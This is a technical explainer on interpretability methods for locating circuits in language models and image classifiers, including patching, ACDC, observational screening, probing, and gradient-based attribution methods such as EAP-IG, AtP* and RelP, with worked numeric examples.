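Heimersheim and Nanda nevertheless recommend going from coarse to fine as a rule of thumb. They start with the residual stream, then move to smaller components, and finally use path patching to find out which components interact. For the example sentence, patching the residual stream at every layer and token takes 12 × 14 = 168 tests. From the results, the researcher can see roughly which layers move the information about the repeated name from the second "John" to the last word, and can look for the responsible heads there.

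The order of the steps can also make the result easier to understand. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how Google's Gemma-2 2B model learns a task from examples in its prompt, first established which token positions exchange information, then removed heads, and finally removed connections. The researchers could have started with the connections, but the earlier steps let them interpret all the connections between two positions together. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) searches over whole blocks, heads and neurons in a single optimization, so it doesn't need a fixed sequence of units.

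### ACDC, an automated greedy search

An exact sweep tests each site with the rest of the network intact. Researchers looking for a circuit by hand usually work backward from the output instead, discarding what they don't need as they go. Conmy and colleagues were the first to automate this routine, with a search called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The search is *greedy*, meaning that it never revisits a connection after deciding whether to keep it.

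1. Start with the full graph and sort its components from the output back to the input.
2. Take the first component and one connection that enters it. Replace the value on that connection with its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the output of the intact model and the output of the pruned one, averaged over the prompts.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a chosen threshold, leave the connection out for good. If not, put it back.
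5. Go on to the next connection, then to the next component, until none are left.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the removals so far have brought the divergence to 0.20. If removing the next connection raises the divergence to 0.23, that connection stays out. If removing the one after that raises it to 0.31, that connection goes back in. The threshold applies only to single steps, so hundreds of small increases can add up to a large one. The researcher therefore has to check the finished circuit as a whole.

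In its best-known success, ACDC searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. It kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. On the name-picking task, one run kept nine heads, all from the published circuit of 26.

The result depends on the order of removal whenever either of two sites is enough for the behavior. Removing the first site changes nothing, so the search leaves it out and then has to keep the second, because the behavior now depends on it. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this with a toy transformer built to contain such a pair, where ACDC found only one of the two heads. Order also mattered in a real network, a two-layer transformer, where the search did better when it went through the heads of each layer in ascending rather than descending order.

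The threshold also strongly affects which connections the search keeps. With a threshold of 0.0575, the search on the name-picking task missed the negative name movers. At about 0.004 it found them, but it kept 443 connections, including some to heads with no known role in the task. Makou and colleagues used ACDC on five models and found that changing the threshold by a factor of 2.5 made the circuit two to three times larger or smaller. There is no rule for choosing the right threshold, so the size of an ACDC circuit is weak evidence of how many sites a behavior needs.

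The choice of measure matters here too. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC recovered the published name-picking circuit across all thresholds, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 no better than chance. ACDC scored 0.87 with the KL divergence but only 0.59 with the logit difference. Using the logit difference, it missed the negative name movers at every threshold. These scores are uncertain because the published circuit may include unnecessary connections and lack important ones.

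ACDC needs about as many tests as an exact sweep of the connections, but it can't run them in parallel because each test depends on earlier results. The nine-head search took eight minutes on one Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU, using 50 prompts and without separating queries, keys and values. Some searches that kept more than a tenth of the connections took several hours. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract their circuits, although their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

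Most later methods replace the individual tests with gradient estimates, which score every connection at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. In their course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) call ACDC's results relatively poor. They think ACDC's lasting contribution is the idea of automating circuit discovery and scoring the algorithms against known circuits.

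Researchers still use ACDC. Makou and colleagues chose it in 2026 over EAP-IG, a leading gradient method, because EAP-IG ranks each connection separately and the top-ranked ones may not join up into a working circuit. In the models they tested with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits retained 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size retained 2% to 15%. Researchers can also use gradients to discard most of the connections and then run ACDC on the rest, which Atkinson and Prakash report works better.

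## Screening by observation, without intervening

An exact sweep and ACDC both need at least one run for every site or connection they test. A researcher can shorten the list beforehand by running the network undisturbed and recording what every part does. A single forward pass gives the values of all sites, so the number of runs depends on the number of prompts, not the number of sites. For the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small, recording 100 prompt pairs takes 200 runs, or two seconds at a hundred runs a second, while an exact sweep takes 10 hours.

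A score computed from such recordings is an *observational measure*. Like any observation, it can't show that the output depends on the site.

### What the measures compute

| Measure | What it computes | What it needs besides the recorded runs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size | How large the site's value is, on average or at its peak | Nothing |
| Correlation | How closely the value rises and falls with the output | Nothing |
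| Mutual information | How much the value reduces uncertainty about the answer | Sorting the values into bins |
| Selectivity | How much more strongly the site responds to one class of inputs | Class labels |
| Probe accuracy | How well a small classifier can read a property from the site's vector | Labels, and training for each site |
| Attention pattern | Which words a head reads from | Nothing |
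| Direct contribution | How much of the logit difference the site writes itself | One multiplication per site |
| Information flow routes | How much each component adds to the vectors that lead to the output | A comparison for each connection |

Activation size is the crudest of these. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), calls it a "first-pass" filter, because a later layer may cancel a large value and a site may stay inactive if the prompts don't require it.

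Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, while mutual information detects any kind. If two answers are equally likely and a neuron is always on for one and always off for the other, its mutual information with the answer is 1 bit. If the neuron is on equally often for both, the mutual information is 0. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) found that sorting a neuron's output into two bins, on and off, gave much the same results as using finer bins.

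For selectivity, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used a formula from neuroscience:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A neuron that averages 6 on pictures of dogs and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron that responds to only one class scores 1.

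The direct contribution comes closest to measuring an effect. The final vector is the sum of everything the components wrote to the residual stream, and apart from a rescaling step, the logit difference is the dot product of that vector with a fixed one. A researcher can therefore take the dot product of each head's output with the same fixed vector to get that head's share of the logit difference. In the name-picking circuit, the negative name movers have a negative share, which distinguishes them from the name movers. Attention patterns can't distinguish the two, because both kinds of head attend to the names. But the S-inhibition heads have almost no share, because they affect the output mainly through the name movers.

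Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, include such indirect contributors by tracing backward from the output. At each point in the network, several incoming vectors add up to a new one, and they score each incoming vector by its closeness to the sum:

closeness = size of the sum − distance between the vector and the sum (or 0 if this is negative)

Sizes and distances here are totals of absolute values. Suppose the vectors (3, 1), (1, 1) and (0, −1) add up to (4, 1), which has size 5. Their distances from the sum are 1, 3 and 6. Closeness is the sum's size minus the distance, with a minimum of 0, so the vectors have closeness 4, 2 and 0, and their shares of the total closeness are 67%, 33% and 0%. The search keeps the connections whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 3%, and repeats the step from there. A component that works against the others, like the third vector,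 can get a share of 0% even though removing it would change the sum.

On the name-picking task, the method took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. It found most of the heads in the published circuit, along with several that were active on nearly every prompt. Ferrando and Voita removed these general-purpose heads by subtracting the results for sentences with three different names, but this also removed the previous-token heads, which belong to the published circuit.

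The choice of contrast mattered as much as it does in patching. For sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the usual contrast is a sentence whose start year ends in 01. The same heads were active on both sentences, which makes sense because the model must still predict a number above 01. They became less important only when the start year ended in 00. Ferrando and Voita treat this as a weakness of patching, but their own comparisons also depend on which contrast is chosen.

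### Three networks in which observation misleads

In the following toy networks, every input is 0 or 1, all combinations are equally likely, and removing a site means setting it to zero.

Ranking sites by their correlation with the output can put a site that has no effect first. In one example, sites A and B copy the inputs x₁ and x₂, and the output is 2A + 2B. Site C computes x₁ + x₂, but the network doesn't use the result. C still correlates perfectly with the output because the output is always twice C. A and B, which produce the output, have correlations of only 0.71.

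**A redundant site.** Sites D and E both copy the input x, and the output is twice the larger of the two. Each correlates perfectly with the output, but removing just one doesn't change the output because the other has the same value. Removing both reduces the output to zero. In a real example, backups take over when the name movers are removed.

Suppose site K is always 1, and the output is 2x + 2K − 2, or 0 if that is negative. The output is 2x with K in place and always 0 without it. K never varies, so it can't correlate with anything and its mutual information with the output is zero.

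| Site | Correlation with the output | Average output, intact | Average output, site removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| C (inert) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D (redundant) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K (constant) | None | 1 | 0 |

Mean ablation and patching would also miss K, because they replace 1 with 1. The output's dependence on K appears only if the researcher sets K to a value it never takes on its own, such as zero.

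A site that does vary can also look irrelevant. Amjad and colleagues give the example of an answer that is the XOR of two neurons. Neither neuron alone gives any information about the answer, but changing either one always flips it, so patching would easily find both.

Inert and redundant sites only add a few unnecessary tests to the shortlist, while constant sites and XOR pairs are false negatives.

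### The one safe exclusion

If a site has exactly the same value on the clean and corrupted prompts, patching it alone replaces that value with itself and has no effect, so the researcher can skip the test.

In the example pair, the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John", the tenth of 14 tokens, with "Mary". GPT-2's heads can read only from the current token and earlier ones, so every site at the first nine tokens has the same value in both runs. This rules out 1,296 of the 2,016 combinations of head and token and leaves 720 to test.

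The exclusion applies only to this prompt pair. The previous-token heads, for example, contribute to the circuit at "went", before the two prompts diverge, so patching with this pair can't detect their contribution.

The values also have to be equal, not just similar, because even a change of 0.01 in a site's value can matter if the output is very sensitive to that site.

The exclusion can fail when the researcher patches several sites together. Suppose F is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and G is the reverse. A third site, H, adds the two, so it is 1 on both prompts. The output is 2F + H, which is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one.

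| Patched into the clean run | F | G | H | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| H | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F and H | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Patching H alone doesn't change the output. But when the researcher patches F alone, H also drops to 0, which accounts for a third of the effect. Patching H together with F holds H at 1 and blocks that part. A researcher who had dropped H from the list would expect the joint patch to lower the output by 3, but it lowers it by only 2.

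An unchanged site is therefore safe to ignore in a joint patch only if the patch changes nothing upstream of it. Sites at the first nine tokens always meet this condition because everything upstream of them is also unchanged, but an unchanged site at a later token may not.

### Selectivity and ablation in image classifiers

In an early and influential study, Morcos and colleagues tested whether observing a unit (a neuron or a convolutional filter) predicts the effect of removing it. They computed the selectivity of each unit in three image classifiers, then set the units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, or practically none. In a network for small color photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Mutual information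 predicted the damage no better. They concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the result depends on the output measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognizes 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Selectivity predicted the drop in overall accuracy poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it predicted the largest drop on any single class well.

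Amjad and colleagues suggested another explanation. In their networks, neurons in deeper layers were generally more selective but also more redundant, so removing them did less damage. Ranking neurons by selectivity across the whole network therefore tends to place deep neurons near the top, even if the more selective neurons within each layer matter more. When they ranked neurons within each layer and removed them cumulatively, selectivity and mutual information did predict the damage in networks with the common ReLU activation function. The relationship was weak in networks with sigmoid activations or with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values during training.

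This doesn't fully explain the original result. Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately, and in the photograph network they found a negative correlation in the early layers and none in the later ones. But that network used batch normalization, so the two studies may not conflict. It seems sensible to rank sites within each layer and use an output measure specific to the behavior.

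Later work shifted to whether networks need selective units at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a penalty on selectivity to the training objective. In one network, this reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of about 2%. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity does matter early in training. But a network that could have learned to do without selective units may still depend on the ones it has, so a researcher can't use either result to decide whether to test a particular selective unit.

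### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Probes raise a similar problem. If a classifier can predict a word's part of speech from a vector, the information is there, but later layers may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing the information from BERT, a Google language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and checking whether its predictions got worse.

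1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the model's vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until none does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let the model predict words from the altered vectors.
5. As a control, remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors and compare the damage.

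Probes identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy and the ends with 83%, where guessing would give about 59%. Yet removing this information slightly raised word prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2% and 94.3% respectively. When the word BERT had to predict was hidden, as in its training, removal lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal (p = 0.87), though six is too few to rule out a relationship.

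The sizes of the other effects were less reliable. Removing grammatical relations, such as which word is the subject, cut accuracy from 94% to 7%, but this meant removing 738 directions from vectors with only 768 entries. Removing 738 random directions cut accuracy to 12%, so most of the drop was not specific to grammar.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three of the properties. With the original removal method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. They then tried *mean projection*, which removes one direction per label: the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all others. For grammatical relations, this removed 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random removal. LEACE,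 which provably removes all linear information about a property, lowered it to 86.8%.

BERT therefore uses grammatical relations, but removing them reduces performance by about 7 to 15 percentage points, not 87. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the phrase-boundary test, so the evidence for that example still comes only from the original experiment.

### Pruning heads before patching

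Accelerated Path Patching, which Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, introduced in November 2025, uses observation only to shorten the list. It adapts a *pruning* method, a technique for making models smaller by deleting the parts that seem least important. The original method scores heads by the size of their weights and activations. The contrastive version multiplies the size of the weights by the difference between the two prompts:

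score = |weight| × size of (clean activation − corrupted activation)

Heads that behave the same way on both prompts score close to zero. This removes many irrelevant heads but also some necessary ones, such as previous-token heads, which attend to the preceding word whatever the prompt is about. The procedure therefore keeps every head that either version selects and runs path patching on those.

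Andersen and colleagues tested the method on five tasks and four models, from GPT-2 small to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Pruning removed 56% to 74% of the heads, and the whole procedure needed 60% to 93% less computation than path patching on the full model. The resulting circuits preserved 70% of the logit difference on average, compared with 76% for ordinary path patching.

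Some losses were much larger than the average. For name-picking in GPT-2 small, ordinary path patching found 21 heads that preserved 97% of the logit difference. The pruned list of 54 heads contained 19 of them, and the final circuit contained 18 and preserved 82%. In GPT-2 large, the pruned list contained only 103 of the 193 heads that path patching had found, and the share preserved fell from 93% to 68%.

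The faster search did not always produce a worse circuit when it missed heads. On a pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, it recovered only 48% of the heads that ordinary path patching had found, but its circuit was almost the same size and preserved more of the logit difference (77% versus 69%). Path patching doesn't necessarily find the best circuit, so overlap with its results is an imperfect test of a screen.

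### Choosing features for steering

Observation is especially tempting with *sparse autoencoders* because they produce so many candidates. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few *features*, which are often easier to interpret than neurons. According to Zhang and colleagues, it typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the vector has entries. For one layer of GPT-2 small, that would be about 12,000 to 98,000 features.

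Researchers use these features for *steering*, which means setting a feature to a chosen strength to push the output toward a concept. A feature that is active on text about a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about that concept, even though it is the obvious one to choose. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behavior was suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods.

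Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, selected features by their effect on the output. Their *output score* measures how well a feature's effect on the model's predictions matches the words that its direction should promote. They steered two of Google's Gemma-2 models with each feature on 50 prompts and measured how often the generated text contained words related to the feature's concept. Discarding features with low output scores gave a higher success rate than discarding the same number at random.

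Computing the output score requires changing the feature, so it is not an observational measure. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) therefore combines the two approaches. It first ranks features by how much more often they are active on task prompts than on neutral ones, and keeps the top 300. It then sets each of these to a fixed strength and discards those that change the output probabilities by less than 0.01 in total. The first step requires only recordings, and it reduces the number of features to test from tens of thousands to 300. However, it misses features that strongly affect the output but are no more active on task prompts than on neutral ones.

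### When the saving is worth the risk

Screening the heads of a small model usually saves too little time to be worthwhile. Sweeping the 54 heads on Andersen and colleagues' list instead of all 144 would save 9,000 runs over 100 prompt pairs, or a minute and a half at a hundred runs a second, but would miss two of the 21 heads that path patching found. The same loss may be acceptable with path patching itself, which tests many more combinations of sender and receiver, or with a much larger model.

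Screening by observation makes more sense when there are tens of thousands of neurons or features and the aim is to find some sites that work, not all of them. A researcher looking for one good feature to steer with loses little if the screen misses ten others. But correlations and probes can't establish that *no other* site matters. Even with many candidates, gradient scores are often a better first screen, because they take little more computation and reflect how the output depends on each site. Observation is harder to avoid where interventions are expensive or permanent, as in biological and symptom networks, where researchers often rank sites by how central they are.

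A researcher who screens by observation can estimate the risk of missing sites that matter by testing a random sample of the rejected ones. If none of 300 has a noticeable effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the rejected sites do. With 36,000 rejected neurons, the screen could still have missed more than 300.

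## Estimating every site's effect with gradients

*Attribution patching* estimates the effects of all sites together, from the slope of the output measure at each site's current value, so it doesn't need the separate runs of an exact sweep. Each prompt pair takes about as much computation as four forward passes, however many sites there are. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the method and tested it on the name-picking task in GPT-2 small.

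### How one backward pass scores every site

A site's *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each number in the site's value. Each slope gives the change in the logit difference per unit of change in that number, with everything downstream recomputing as usual. If the slopes stayed constant all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one, the effect of a patch would be exactly

estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) · gradient at the clean value

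The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose a head writes only two numbers, (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 2) on the corrupted one, and its gradient is (0.4, −0.1). The change is (−2, 1), so the estimate is −2 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.1) = −0.9. Patching this head should lower the logit difference by about 0.9.

The gradients come from a *backward pass*, the computation that also drives training. It starts at the output and works back toward the input. By the chain rule of calculus, the slopes at one layer follow from the slopes at the layer after it, so a single trip through the network gives the slopes at every site. For each prompt pair, the researcher does the following:

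1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the value of every site.
2. Run the clean prompt and store the values again.
3. Run a backward pass from the clean logit difference and store the gradient at every site.
4. Multiply each site's change by its gradient.

The last step takes almost no time. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, which brings the total for each prompt pair to the equivalent of four forward passes. At a hundred runs a second, 100 prompt pairs in GPT-2 small take 4 seconds, compared with 10 hours for an exact sweep of the neurons. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold speedup for the heads of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, on a prompt of 100 tokens, but admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair because a researcher could also do exact patching from coarse to fine.

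Each backward pass starts from one number, so a second output measure requires a second backward pass. The direction of patching determines which prompt the gradients are taken on. Nanda restores clean values in a corrupted run and takes the gradients on the corrupted prompt, while Kramár and colleagues do the reverse, as in the formula above.

### Scoring connections

The same idea works for connections. A component's input is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, so corrupting one sender's contribution shifts the receiver's input by exactly the change in that sender's output. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) scores each connection as

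estimated effect = (sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · gradient at the receiver's input

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) represents GPT-2 small as a graph with 157 senders: the input embeddings, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. The graph has 445 receiving inputs, counting each head's query, key and value separately. The forward passes supply the 157 changes and the backward pass supplies the 445 gradients. Scoring each of the 32,491 connections then takes one multiplication of two lists, the sender's change and the receiving input's gradient.

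In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) kept the connections with the highest scores and compared them with published circuits. Their method, EAP, recovered the circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks and used a small fraction of the compute.

The estimates were not very accurate. On the task of completing Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects, and the fitted line suggests that they were about twice as large as the exact effects. A ranking can still be useful despite such errors if the important connections score higher than the rest. Running ACDC on the connections that EAP had kept improved the result further.

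### When the slope is not typical

The estimate is inaccurate when the slope at the starting value differs from the slopes on the way to the new value. The error can be large for the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, because it is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

| Input moves from | to | Actual change in the output | Change predicted from the starting slope |
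|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | +0.122 | +0.125 |
| 0 | +6 | +0.498 | +1.5 |
| +6 | 0 | −0.498 | −0.015 |
| +6 | −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 |

The prediction is good for the small change. From 0 to +6, it is three times too large and exceeds the sigmoid's full range. From +6 to −6, the output drops by almost its full range, but the prediction is 34 times too small because the curve is nearly flat at +6. This failure is called *saturation*.

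Attention weights saturate in this way. If only one word's key changes, the head's attention to that word is a sigmoid of the match between key and query. A head that puts 99.75% of its attention on "Mary" is at the +6 end of the curve, so the gradient at the query is close to zero, even though a different query could move nearly all of that attention elsewhere. In Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives among the queries and keys, often where a patch would have changed the attention a lot.

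Choosing the site carefully avoids some of these errors. A neuron's input passes through a curved activation function, while its output goes straight into a weighted sum. Exact patching gives the same result at either point, but Kramár and colleagues use the output because the gradient estimate is more accurate there.

The basic method fails when the output measure is the KL divergence. The divergence between the intact model's output and itself is 0, its minimum, so the gradient there is 0 and every site scores 0. Syed and colleagues therefore used the logit difference and similar measures.

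### When effects nearly cancel

A site can affect the output directly, through what it writes to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that read it. Suppose the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, so the total is 0.2. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 10%, at −1.98, the estimated total is 0.02, and the site looks ten times less important than it is.

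Kramár and colleagues looked for this pattern in the three neurons of Pythia-12B whose scores improved most when they corrected for cancellation. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been among indirect effects.

### AtP*: recomputing attention and blocking layers

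Kramár and colleagues combine a repair for each of these failures in a method they call AtP*.

For saturated attention, they compute the step that causes the trouble exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network. To score a query, they combine the corrupted query with the clean keys, recompute the attention weights, and multiply the change in each weight by the gradient at that weight:

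estimated effect = sum over words of (new weight − clean weight) × gradient at the weight

Suppose a weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025 and the gradient at the weight is 2. The corrected estimate is −0.995 × 2 = −1.99, while the ordinary one is about −0.06. Correcting the estimates for keys takes more computation, because changing a key affects every later word that might attend to it. But changing one key leaves the other words' weights in the same proportions to each other, which simplifies the calculation. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

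The repair for cancellation, *GradDrop*, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero. If the canceling effect runs through the blocked layer, it disappears from that estimate and the other effect becomes visible. The final score averages the sizes of the estimates:

score = (sum over layers of |estimate with that layer blocked|) / (number of layers − 1)

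The divisor is one less than the number of layers because blocking the site's own layer always gives zero. If the site with an estimated total of 0.02 is in a 12-layer model, and its whole indirect effect runs through one later layer, then blocking that layer gives 2.0, blocking the site's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.02. The score is (2.0 + 0.2) / 11 = 0.2. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, but it is ten times the original estimate, so the site is much more likely to be tested exactly.

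GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. It helps less when the researcher averages over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another.

### EAP-IG: averaging along a path

Another way to deal with a misleading slope is to measure it in several places. Hanna and colleagues do this in *EAP-IG* (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). They blend the embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in m steps, run the network on each blend, and average the gradients:

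estimated effect = (sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · average gradient at the receiver's input

For the sigmoid, five evenly spaced steps from −6 to +6 give slopes of 0.026, 0.178, 0.178, 0.026 and 0.002, which average 0.082. Multiplying by −12 predicts a change of −0.984, close to the true −0.995. Averaging also makes the KL divergence usable, because its gradient is generally not zero on the blended inputs.

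Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough, which makes the method at most about five times slower than EAP. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, they compared circuits from the two methods and circuits based on exact tests of each connection.

- On agreement between subject and verb, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. Many of the heads EAP chose had no incoming connections in the circuit, so they were useless and had to go. EAP also missed the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, which the other methods found.
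- On naming the category of an object, EAP-IG with the KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 connections, while EAP was about halfway there. Circuits based on exact tests did worse than EAP-IG here, so even perfect single-site scores don't guarantee the best circuit.
- On name-picking, neither gradient method got much above a faithfulness of 0.6 with the logit difference, while exact tests quickly passed 0.8.

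On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects, higher than EAP's. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and it ranked the full list of connections less accurately than EAP did. Its advantage was in the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for a circuit.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out another inaccuracy in EAP-IG. The method multiplies the average slope by the total change in the site's value, which is correct only if that value changes evenly as the inputs blend. If most of the change happens in one step, the slope at that step should count for more.

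*EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path with one that adapts to the model's gradients to avoid flat regions. This doesn't seem worth the extra computation. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), EAP-GP did worse than EAP-IG on both tasks and both models tested. On name-picking in the standard model, the area under EAP-GP's faithfulness curve was −0.97, compared with +0.87 for EAP-IG.

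### RelP: changing the backward rules

Averaging needs several backward passes. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced *relevance patching*, which needs only one. The method keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The researcher changes how the backward pass treats certain operations and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

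| Operation | Changed rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalization, which divides a vector by its size | Treat the size as a constant |
| Activation function | Replace the slope with the output divided by the input |
| Multiplication of two signals, as in many newer MLP layers | Halve the gradient |
| Attention (optional) | Treat the attention weights as constants |

The rule for normalization matters most for large sites such as the residual stream. Suppose the output is the first entry of a vector divided by the vector's length. The clean vector is (4, 3) and the corrupted one is (−4, 3), both of length 5, so the output falls from 0.8 to −0.8, a change of −1.6. The ordinary gradient predicts a change of only −0.58 because it extrapolates from how the length changes near the clean vector. Holding the length constant gives exactly −1.6. The match is exact only because the two lengths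 are equal, but Kramár and colleagues expect clean and corrupted values to be of similar size on average.

Halving the gradient prevents double counting. If a layer multiplies 3 by 4, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 12 twice, or 24 in total, although the output is only 12.

Holding the attention weights constant hides any effect that works by redirecting attention. The S-inhibition heads in the name-picking circuit influence the output mainly this way, so they would lose most of their score. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left this rule out of their experiments.

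RelP and ordinary attribution patching were each compared with exact patching on 100 name-picking prompt pairs in eight models. The table shows each method's correlation with exact patching for three of the models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
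| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP improves on ordinary attribution patching most for MLP outputs, where attribution patching was useless in GPT-2 large. For attention outputs in GPT-2 small, however, attribution patching was slightly better than RelP. RelP's scores explain only 30% to 39% of the variance in the exact effects for Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models. This is a concern because researchers most need estimates for larger models.

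RelP also shares a limitation with the ordinary gradient because both use slopes from a single run. If a neuron is off on the clean prompt, its output divided by its input is close to zero, so RelP assigns little effect to anything that would switch it on.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from January 2026, applied RelP to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on held-out sentences, and removing them destroyed nearly all of the behavior. At the same quality, RelP's circuits were smaller than those found by integrated gradients, and RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten. This is good evidence that RelP can find a working set of neurons in a fairly large model, but it doesn't show how closely the scores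 match each neuron's exact effect.

### Screening, then verifying

Kramár and colleagues use gradient scores only to decide which sites to test first. They rank all sites by the absolute value of the estimated effect, then verify the estimates by patching sites one at a time, starting at the top, and measuring each effect exactly.

Verification removes each false positive with one run, but it doesn't find false negatives. A site with a badly wrong estimate can be anywhere below the stopping point, even if the exact effects shrink further down the list.

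Their measure of a method's quality, the *cost of verified recall*, reflects this difference. It is the number of forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then verify sites in order of estimated effect until the K sites with the largest true effects have all been verified. Suppose computing the estimates takes 4 passes, and the sites with the four largest true effects rank 2nd, 1st, 5th and 3,000th by estimated effect.

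| K | Sites to verify | Total cost | Cost with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 3,004 | 4 |

The false positives in places 3 and 4 add only two runs, while the single false negative adds almost 3,000. Counting these extra runs requires knowing the true ranking, so researchers can use the count to compare methods on examples where someone has already tested every site. In ordinary use, a researcher can only estimate what the screen has missed, for example with a statistical bound on the remaining effects.

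Kramár and colleagues measured how much compute each method needed on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested neurons on prompts such as "City: Barcelona, Country:", using a Chinese city in the corrupted version. They tested the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads on sentences where the model has to pick the right name. The alternatives to gradient estimates included patching sites in random order and several ways of patching many sites at once.

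Attribution patching found the most important sites with less computation than every alternative that didn't use gradients, and AtP* improved on it. For attention sites, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. When the researchers required only 90% of the top sites instead of all of them, the remaining false negatives added little computation, so there were few of them. The methods also worked nearly as well when the clean and corrupted prompts were unrelated text fragments instead of a carefully matched pair.

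This strongly supports using gradients as a screen, at least for small sites in this family of models. Kramár and colleagues evaluated only the rankings, so their results don't show whether the estimated effect sizes are accurate.

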